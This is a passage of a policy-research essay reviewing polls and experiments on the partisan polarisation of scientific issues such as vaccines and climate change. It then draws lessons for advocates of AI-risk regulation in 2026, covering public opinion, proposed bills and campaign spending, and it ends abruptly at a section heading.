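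Kahan's finding no longer holds for vaccines, and most of the change happened within about four years of 2019. It is hard to tell whether it still holds for GM food. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science* cites a 2024 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which asked people how willing they were to accept green energy, artificial intelligence, gene-based medicine and GM food. Americans on the right were 41 points more likely than those on the left to be hesitant or resistant, but that figure combines all four, and green energy already divided the parties sharply. Kahan also warned that polls on GM food are a poor guide to behavior, because most people don't know what it is and eat large amounts of it while telling pollsters they worry about it.

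### How a gap can grow without anyone changing their mind

Suppose two parties have 100 members each, and 50 members of each are worried about climate change. If 20 worried members of the second party swap places with 20 unworried members of the first, the first party will have 70 worried members and the second will have 30. A 40-point gap has opened through *partisan sorting*, although 100 of the 200 people are still worried. A pollster would have recorded the same figures if nobody had switched parties, but 20 members of the first had started to worry and 20 members of the second had stopped.

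Between 2001 and 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Gallup's polling on the cause of warming grew by 42 points, but the national figure barely moved. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution, which implies about 61 percent overall. In 2026 the overall figure was 64 percent. Sorting, in which people move to the party that shares their views, could have produced this pattern, and so could people in the two parties changing their minds in opposite directions.

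National support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell from 82 to 69 percent between 2019 and 2025. Republicans are a little under half of the public, so their 27-point drop accounts for about 12 of those 13 points. Sorting can't explain the national decline, because people switching parties doesn't change the national total. Young adults replacing older ones had only a small effect, so some Republicans must have changed their minds.

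Sorting may explain more of the change in trust in scientists. *The Strange New Politics of Science* argues that people who distrust powerful institutions have been moving to the right, and people who trust them to the left. Americans without a college degree, who trust scientists less, have also been moving towards the Republicans. In one 2023 survey, 84 percent of graduates but 56 percent of people with a high school education or less had at least some confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Among Democrats alone, the difference between these two groups was nearly 30 points.

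Voters switching parties plausibly explains a slow widening of the partisan gap in trust in science, but probably not the sudden one around the pandemic. Between 2018 and 2021, trust fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 11 among Democrats. Pew interviewed the same voters in 2018 and 2020 and found that about 9 percent of each party had moved to the other. Even if every switcher had held the opinion typical of their new party, that would have widened the gap by at most 18 points, and people switch parties for many reasons other than their view of scientists.

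### Education and polarisation

If people rejected scientific findings only because they didn't know about them, party differences should be smaller among the well educated. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested this with the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey by the University of Chicago. They measured education by people's highest qualification, whether they had taken science courses, and their score on a test of scientific knowledge.

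More educated liberals and conservatives were further apart than less educated ones on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, by at least two measures of education. This pattern didn't appear for nanotechnology or GM food, and beliefs about GM food weren't related to political or religious identity.

Drummond and Fischhoff offered several explanations but could not test them. Educated people may be better at defending what they already believe, or may become overconfident faster than they become knowledgeable. They may also be more likely to know which side their party has taken, which would explain why education made no difference on GM food, where the parties had not taken sides. The climate result is weaker than the others because it comes from only 141 people, and the question asked how concerned they were, not whether they thought the climate was changing.

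Pew's 2026 survey, which had a much larger sample, also found a wider partisan gap on climate change among people with more education, but only because Democrats' answers varied with education. Among Democrats, 63 percent of those with a high school education or less and 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree said that human activity was the main cause of warming. Among Republicans, the figure was about 20 percent at every level, so the gap grew from about 43 points to about 70. Republicans with more education were less likely to be unsure, but mainly because more of them said the warming was natural. A 2021 comparison of 64 countries by the psychologist Gabriela Czarnek and two colleagues similarly found that, in richer countries, right-wing views weakened the link between education and belief in climate change but did not reverse it.

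Curiosity may work differently from education. In a 2017 study by Kahan and colleagues, conservative Republicans who enjoyed science for its own sake were more likely than other conservative Republicans to accept that people are warming the planet.

### Trust in scientists and a role for them in policy

In the General Social Survey, Republicans had more confidence in science than Democrats did from the 1970s until about the turn of the century, but they had fallen behind by around 2008. Pew has asked a slightly different question, about confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, 85 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence. By late 2023, the Republican figure had fallen to 61 percent. In late 2024, the figures were 66 percent for Republicans and 88 percent for Democrats, and the gap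 was about as wide in the results Pew published in January 2026.

Most Republicans still trust scientists, but fewer want them to take an active role in policy debates. Pew's 2024 survey also asked whether scientists should take such a role or stick to establishing facts, and 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans wanted an active role. At least 31 percent of Republicans must therefore have trusted scientists but wanted them to stay out of policy debates.

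Republicans were more open to scientists' involvement when asked about a specific subject. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of Republicans thought medical scientists should have a major role in decisions about childhood vaccine policy, compared with 85 percent of Democrats. But more Republicans, 71 percent, wanted parents of young children to have a major role. Republicans were also twice as likely as Democrats to think that drug companies' interests influence vaccine research most of the time.

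Trust in an official body depends heavily on who runs it. In March 2020, about 85 percent of people in each party trusted the CDC, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026). In April 2025, soon after Kennedy became health secretary, about 70 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans trusted it for vaccine information. In its February report, KFF (2026) put the figures at 55 and 43 percent. The gap narrowed from 19 to 12 points because trust fell faster among Democrats than among Republicans.

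Answers to other questions also seem to change with the party in power. Smith (2026) reports that 65 percent of Democrats think the United States is losing ground to other countries in science, up 28 points since 2023, while the share of Republicans who think so fell by 12 points to 32 percent.

### Who moved first, and whether it mattered

Surveys taken years apart can't establish whether leaders or voters moved first. Most of the fall in Republican support for school vaccine requirements came before Kennedy became health secretary, so he can't have caused that part of it in office. But Republican governors were fighting Covid-19 mandates during the same years, and the figures for 2019 and 2023 don't show whether their opposition or the fall in support came first. The supporters who booed Trump in 2021 for recommending the Covid-19 vaccine were not following his lead, though they may have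 been following someone else's.

In 1997 voters had not yet divided by party over whether global warming had begun, but climate scientists had already lost much of their power to set the agenda, so the partisan split among voters can't have caused that loss. Polls are less helpful for dating the change on nuclear power. Gallup's question about nuclear energy goes back only to 1994, long after specialists lost their monopoly, and Cohen and Lichter's 1980 survey covered decision-makers and activists, not voters.

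Surveys also can't show whether public opinion changed how much power experts had, and national majorities did not always get the policies they favored. In 2016 more people in Pew's poll sided with the FBI than with Apple, but Congress never gave the police the access they wanted. *One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, supported school vaccine requirements. It also found that 58 percent opposed reducing the childhood vaccine schedule, which the administration had done two months before the poll began.

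National figures may be the wrong ones to look at. The same poll found that 42 percent supported a shorter schedule, and a president may care more about the voters who chose him than about the majority. To test that, researchers would need to know which voters officials were trying to please with each decision, which they can't learn from polls of the public.

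## What experiments show about parties, scientists and persuasion

Polls can't show whether voters follow party leaders, but researchers can test this by telling a randomly chosen group where the leaders stand. Most of these experiments take place online and last a few minutes.

### When people hear that the parties are divided

In 2013 James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus published an influential experiment on how people respond to arguments when the parties move apart. They asked Americans about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to let some immigrants who had arrived as children stay legally. Most participants read one argument for the proposal and one against, and the researchers varied how strong each argument was. They told some participants nothing about the parties. They told the rest where the parties stood, and also either that the parties were far apart or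 that they were not.

People who learned nothing about the parties, or heard that they were not far apart, mostly sided with the stronger argument. People who heard that the parties were far apart moved towards their own party's position even when the other side had the better argument. They also rated their own party's argument as stronger and felt more confident in the opinions they ended up with.

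Pate, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* that the experiment had 26 groups, the smallest with only 44 people. Averages from groups that small are imprecise. They gave this experiment and three similar ones to ten mostly small language models, and none closely matched the human answers. Researchers who want to check the result therefore still need to recruit people.

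Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran a larger test in 2023, with 4,531 American partisans, 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Telling people where their party's leader stood often changed their views more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive to people who had been told that their leader disagreed as to people who had not. The study is better evidence than the 2013 result because it covers many more issues. It suggests that people still respond to an expert's argument when their party's leader disagrees, though the leader's position influences them more.

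Hearing that the public is divided may instead lead people to moderate their own views on issues. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that they do this because they dislike the idea of a deeply divided society, but that their dislike of the other party grows.

For *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), Flores, Cole and colleagues showed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States one of two Covid-19 plans in August 2020. One plan put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, and the other put economic recovery first, with a six-month lockdown and fewer restrictions. Participants read that the plan came from left-leaning politicians, right-leaning politicians, a coalition of the two, or experts including the World Health Organization.

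People preferred a plan from their own side's politicians to the same plan from the other side's. Plans from experts or coalitions drew broader support. This depolarising effect was modest, at an estimated 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, though it was 0.37 in Sweden, where party cues also seem to have divided people more. The United States was not exceptionally polarised. When the researchers asked 2,463 of the American participants that autumn about sharing vaccines with other countries, they found the same pattern.

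Plans from experts still divided people less, even though the World Health Organization was hardly a neutral sponsor for Americans by then. President Trump had begun withdrawing from it the month before. Flores, in an account by the University of Colorado Boulder, recommended keeping prominent politicians "out of the spotlight of crisis communication". Experimenters can do that by changing a sentence, but it is harder in a real lockdown, which a government has to order.

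### What people infer about an expert's values

Dan Kahan theorizes that people trust experts who seem to share their outlook. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this theory on 1,538 American adults in 2007, while states were arguing over whether to require the vaccine for school. They classified participants by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and whether they put individual freedom or the needs of the community first.

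The researchers invented four professors, all white men, and gave each a photograph and a list of books. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. In the main part of the experiment, 1,032 people read an argument for vaccinating all girls from one professor and an argument against it from another, paired at random. Another 252 people read the same arguments without the professors, and 254 read no arguments. The table gives estimates of how risky typical members of the two groups that disagreed most thought the vaccine was, on a scale from 1 to 4.

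| What participants saw | People who favour hierarchy and individualism | People who favour equality and community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each professor on the side his books suggest | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Each professor on the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

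Swapping the professors removed about four-fifths of the gap, even though the arguments were identical. But these figures are predictions from a statistical model, and values and the professors' identities together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in people's answers. The participants who saw professors took part four months after the others, so news during those months could explain some of the rise in the gap from 0.57 to 0.83.

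Two details affect how far the result applies. First, the researchers told everyone at the start that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination and others opposed it, and then showed equal numbers on each side. The experiment therefore tested how people choose between divided experts, and a nearly unanimous field might be more persuasive. Second, reading the two arguments made people warier of the vaccine whatever their values. Average perceived risk rose from 2.31 to 2.81, an increase about three times as large as the gap between the two groups when they had read no arguments.

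Kahan and colleagues advised against arranging for experts to take surprising positions, because people who suspect manipulation may harden their views. They thought this had happened in Texas, where Governor Perry seemed an unexpected supporter of the vaccine until his links to its manufacturer came out. They preferred encouraging people with different values to join both sides of the debate, which cut the gap to 0.50 in their estimates.

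### Whether skill makes bias worse

Researchers have argued most over Kahan's later claim that people who are good at reasoning are more biased about political subjects. In an experiment published in 2017, he and his colleagues showed 1,111 people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest number, but only 75 percent of its users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this.

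Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether gun control reduces crime. People who were good with numbers now did much better than the rest mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan argued that they used their skill to look harder at results they disliked.

In 2017, other researchers tried to replicate this finding and failed. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project responded in a paper that their sample was too small to detect the effect, and reported a successful replication of its own. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) used a large, nationally representative American sample and covered five contentious issues, so that objection is harder to make against it. Participants read the numbers more accurately when the result suited their politics, but those who were better with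 numbers were more accurate whether or not they liked the result.

The bias therefore seems to be real, but the evidence that skill makes it worse is weak. This makes it less likely that clever self-deception explains why educated Democrats and Republicans are further apart on climate change than less educated ones.

Researchers sometimes find no partisan bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted invented data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well. Republicans were still less likely to be vaccinated, possibly because people can read a table correctly without believing the study it came from.

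Experts can be biased too. In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that political ideology predicted what critical care doctors believed about Covid-19 treatments, as it did for the public. The doctors' preferences for partisan cable news contributed to the division, but their exposure to research did not. The researchers also described a study to participants as a test of either ivermectin, a drug many conservatives had promoted, or an unnamed treatment. Participants judged the evidence differently when the drug was named.

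### When scientists take sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 he randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read either a summary of the endorsement or an announcement about the journal's new design.

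*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered Trump supporters' belief that the journal is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 20th percentile. The share of Trump supporters who asked for a *Nature* article on how well vaccines worked against new variants fell from 37 to 23 percent. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose slightly, but they were not significantly more likely to request the article. The endorsement did not measurably change what either group thought of the candidates.

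The harm to scientists in general was much smaller. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and their views on climate change did not change significantly. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) re-analysed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general. They recruited no new participants, so their check can't show whether the effect would appear in a new sample.

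Scientists who argue for a policy seem to risk much less. In an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues published in 2017, 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. Some statements only gave information, and others called for specific policies. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups, including the one in which he supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

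Kotcher's experiment had about 200 people in each group, which was probably too few to detect a fall as small as the one Zhang found in trust in scientists generally, but easily enough to detect one as large as the fall in trust in *Nature*. So Kotcher's finding of no harm to the scientist himself really does differ from Zhang's result, but the finding of no harm to other scientists may not.

A likely reason for the difference is that an endorsement shows more clearly than a policy proposal which party someone wants to win. In 2024, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg tested this more directly by showing 1,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics with political posts based on real ones. People rated politically neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more strongly left-wing or right-wing, especially among readers who disagreed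 with them.

People may also hold a journal to a stricter standard than a person because they expect an institution to be impartial. Zhang found that trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure the journal had made one. By the same reasoning, people may lose little trust in a climate scientist who supports lower emissions, because they expect that view. Comparing trust in the same scientist after endorsing a candidate, a policy or neither would separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

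Both groups of researchers also measured trust immediately after one message. Advocates who repeat a policy position for years alongside politicians from one party may come to look like party supporters, even if no single statement reduces trust in them.

### Consensus, warnings and unexpected messengers

The simplest remedy is to tell people how much scientists agree. Kahan doubted this would work, because people who already distrust climate scientists might dismiss the message. In one study, Republicans who doubted climate change appeared to resent the message, though the researchers found this only when they looked at subgroups. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) repeated the test with a large national sample and found no such backlash.

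In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, published in 2024, Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the effect of telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but it strengthened their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. It worked better on people on the right and on people with little trust in climate scientists, partly because their initial estimates were further off.

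Another 2024 study tested eleven climate messages, including one on scientific consensus, on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most effective messages raised belief in climate change or support for climate policy by 2 or 3 percent. None made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for tree planting. Consensus messages are inexpensive and safe, but they change opinion very little.

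Opponents can also cancel the effect of telling people that scientists agree. In an experiment with 2,167 Americans, published in 2017 by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, a message about the scientific consensus on global warming raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a petition claiming that thousands of American scientists rejected global warming. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

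Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested warnings about politicised science in 2015, using two newer technologies. They asked people about fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, and about carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon that engineers hoped to use in solar panels. In Pate and colleagues' summary of the results from 12 groups, scientific information increased support for the technologies, and claims that politicised the science reduced it. Warnings beforehand, corrections afterwards and requests to judge the information even-handedly all helped to restore support.

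Requests to be even-handed have had mixed results, though. In a 2014 experiment, Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook asked people about a 2007 energy law. Some participants expected to justify their opinion of the law, which should have made them think carefully, but their answers did not differ from those of a comparison group. Others expected to explain why they supported their party, and they moved closer to its position. Careful thinking may have helped in the technology experiment because people were not shown where the parties stood.

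Messengers from the side being persuaded have done better outside surveys, though the evidence is thin. In 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues published a test of a month of online video ads aimed at Republicans in two congressional districts. The speakers included Bob Inglis, a Republican who had lost his seat after supporting a carbon tax, and a retired Air Force general. The campaign increased Republicans' acceptance of climate change by several percentage points.

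In October 2021 another team spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in randomly chosen counties, showing a 27-second video of Trump recommending the Covid-19 vaccine. They estimated that the advertisements led to 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in all, at a cost of less than a dollar each. The evidence was weak, because there was nearly a one in ten chance of a rise that large even if the advertisements had no effect.

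Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used chatbots to vary a speaker's party separately from the speaker's opinion. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to support one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

When people talked to a supporter of the other party who agreed with them on an issue, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 11 percent. Talking to a supporter of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 7 percent, mostly by making people cooler towards their own side. Neither kind of conversation changed their views on the issue. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. These results might encourage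 an expert who wants less hostility between the parties, but they offer little help to one who wants people to accept a finding.

### What short experiments leave out

Most people in these studies had heard about the issue for years beforehand. The comparison group in a climate experiment already knows roughly where the parties stand, so one more party cue can make little difference even if years of cues made a large one. Zhang's result shows this, since people who already believed that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate reacted least. Experiments on new subjects such as carbon nanotubes avoid this problem, but they can't show the effect of years of campaigning.

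Repetition could also help the experts. A message that shifts opinion slightly might have a larger effect if people heard it every week, or they might stop listening, and few researchers have the money to find out which.

Most experiments also leave out organised opponents. In the petition experiment, the researchers chose the petition in advance and could write a detailed rebuttal. A real opponent would respond to the rebuttal with a new petition. Real opponents also choose when to speak, often when a vote is near.

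Politicians seldom take part in these experiments, but they can be as biased as voters. In an experiment published in 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private providers of services. The politicians misread figures that contradicted their ideology, and their views influenced them more when they received more evidence.

Jonas Hjort and colleagues got a better result in a Brazilian study published in 2021. They told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and these mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters were cheap and no party opposed them. The two studies fit the view that politicians use expert advice most readily when it is cheap to follow and their own party has no position on the issue.

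Experiments can show that voters respond to party cues, but researchers can't randomly assign a party's platform, a primary election or a health secretary. Only historical accounts can explain why Republican leaders turned against climate policy, or why Kennedy dismissed a vaccine panel that most of the public had never heard of.

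## What this means for AI risk advocates

People who want governments to act on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often look to climate change and nuclear power for clues about their prospects. They worry mostly about disasters, including human extinction, that could happen if people misuse AI systems or lose control of them. In 2026 the issue became prominent in American politics, and the parties began to diverge on it but did not settle into opposite positions.

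### Attention and opinion in late 2026

How prominent AI appears as a political issue depends on the measure. Before the November midterm elections, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue most important to their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, compare this with campaign spending, where technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Voters asked for one issue leave out everything else, but they can easily call an issue important when a pollster brings it up. AI was probably a real but secondary concern for most voters.

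Much of the concern was about data centres, which need land and large amounts of electricity. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, opposition to them helped shape key races. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That gap of roughly 25 points is wider than recent gaps on nuclear power and the measles vaccine, but far narrower than the one on climate change. But about eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, thought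 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling the issue. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July poll that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

Agreement weakens when a question mentions a tradeoff. In a September Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Agreement on climate change weakened in the same way.

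### What party leaders want

President Trump's words and policies on AI do not match. In June he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, which Cameron considered a sharp change of direction (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). In September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026), and in posts that same week he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Later that month he told agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He also set up a task force that had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet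 factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). By December the task force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Republican voters therefore have no clear party cue to follow.

Republicans in Congress are divided too. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced systems, and have been pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that escape control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). But by the end of September, cross-party talks in the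 Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Democrats then won both chambers by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027. He points out that with 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could still veto the law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main bills of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

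| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers would need a licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

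The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The new bills leave stronger state laws alone. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally signed on to the revised version, so two of the three bills have no Republican sponsor. This may be an early sign of a partisan split, or it may just reflect how new the bills are.

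Campaign money went to both sides of the argument over AI regulation. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, received money from two venture capitalists and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Gage reports that it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that industry groups were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Public First, a pro-safety network that received $40 million from Anthropic, backed candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That reading is generous, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and Republicans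 lost regardless of who funded them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

### Left and right in other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose or to their general support for regulation. People who thought AI risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

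Politicians do divide by party over AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for what parties said about AI and work. Mainstream and radical right parties wanted to encourage AI, while the radical left was the clearest supporter of restricting it. Social democrats leaned towards adoption, and greens split evenly. Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties. The speeches concerned jobs, so parties might divide differently over catastrophic risks.

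Both findings can be true, because voters often divide after their leaders do, as Americans did on climate change. The international survey also didn't name any parties, so it can't show what people would prefer once they knew which party had proposed a rule.

### Where AI differs from the five cases

Many leading AI experts work for the companies that an AI law would regulate. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. In that case, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

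Outsiders also depend on the companies for evidence. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. The Atomic Energy Commission also withheld evidence, but Henry Kendall could criticise it from a university post.

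AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is much more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of warming. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. AI has advanced a lot since then, so opinions have probably changed, but a politician who wants a credentialed sceptic can still find one easily.

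Some company leaders have asked for slower development so that regulation can catch up, which oil companies never did. Like the American makers of CFCs, AI companies have reason to accept rules that also bind their foreign rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies pace their work, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complains that Amodei seems unwilling to go first. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies should stop even if others don't. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for standards that keep people in control, but Brockman has also given money to a network that wants one federal law to override state laws.

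AI is also changing much faster than the other five subjects did. Nuclear specialists took about six years to lose their monopoly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

### Alliances with both parties

In his history of climate politics, Jeffrey Heninger blames the climate movement's alliance with Democrats for much of the partisan division, and he draws advice for AI risk advocates from that history. His most important recommendation is to build relationships with politicians, staff and think tanks in both parties from the start. He also advises activists not to give up on one party when a split begins, because the split can still get worse. He argues that badly designed bills are dangerous because opponents can unite against them. He compares AI safety today with environmentalism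 in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds.

The encryption case supports Heninger's advice, but Republican allies such as John McCain could not get a climate law through the Senate. Public First followed something close to that advice in 2026, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. A national swing probably caused those losses, but the network now has more allies among Democrats than Republicans.

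The ozone treaty suggests that the sacrifices a policy requires matter more than friendship. Testing a model before release takes a company some money and a few weeks, while in voters' minds, slowing development could make the country lose its lead. Advocates can probably keep Republican allies for testing more easily than for a slowdown.

Another objection is that polarisation harmed climate policy less than Heninger assumes. American greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 15 percent between 2005 and 2022, roughly twice as much as Canada's, although Canada had a national carbon price and the United States did not. But American emissions fell largely because cheap gas replaced coal, and advocates can't count on similar luck with AI. The objection is stronger if the next few years matter most, because a law that one party passes and the other repeals in 2029 might still achieve much of its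 purpose. But Trump is president until then, so Democrats can't pass a law unless he agrees or enough Republicans join them to override his veto.

### Avoiding other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, begins with an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would reasonably wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. The essayist accepts that AI safety is political, since it means asking governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies, but argues that its advocates lose credibility with people who don't already agree each time they give an opinion on an unrelated issue such as housing, immigration or the Middle East. The essayist proposes that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, that prominent advocates keep other causes to themselves,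 and that the movement recruit champions on the left and the right.

The experiments on trust support most of this, since *Nature* lost far more credibility by endorsing a candidate than a climate scientist did by supporting a policy. They also count against the essay's exception for endorsements over AI. A voter who sees a safety group paying for a candidate's advertisements may conclude that it belongs to the candidate's party, whatever the group's reasons.

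Some readers of the essay disagreed with its premise. One argued that avoiding the left had been a mistake, because safety-minded people who lacked the left's suspicion of business went to work for AI companies and helped them race. The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so rejects the idea that it could transform the world. Another reader expected AI to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right, which would fit the Politico poll's finding about China.

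Discipline has limits in any case, because activists can't control what politicians such as Al Gore say about their issue.

### Legislating quietly

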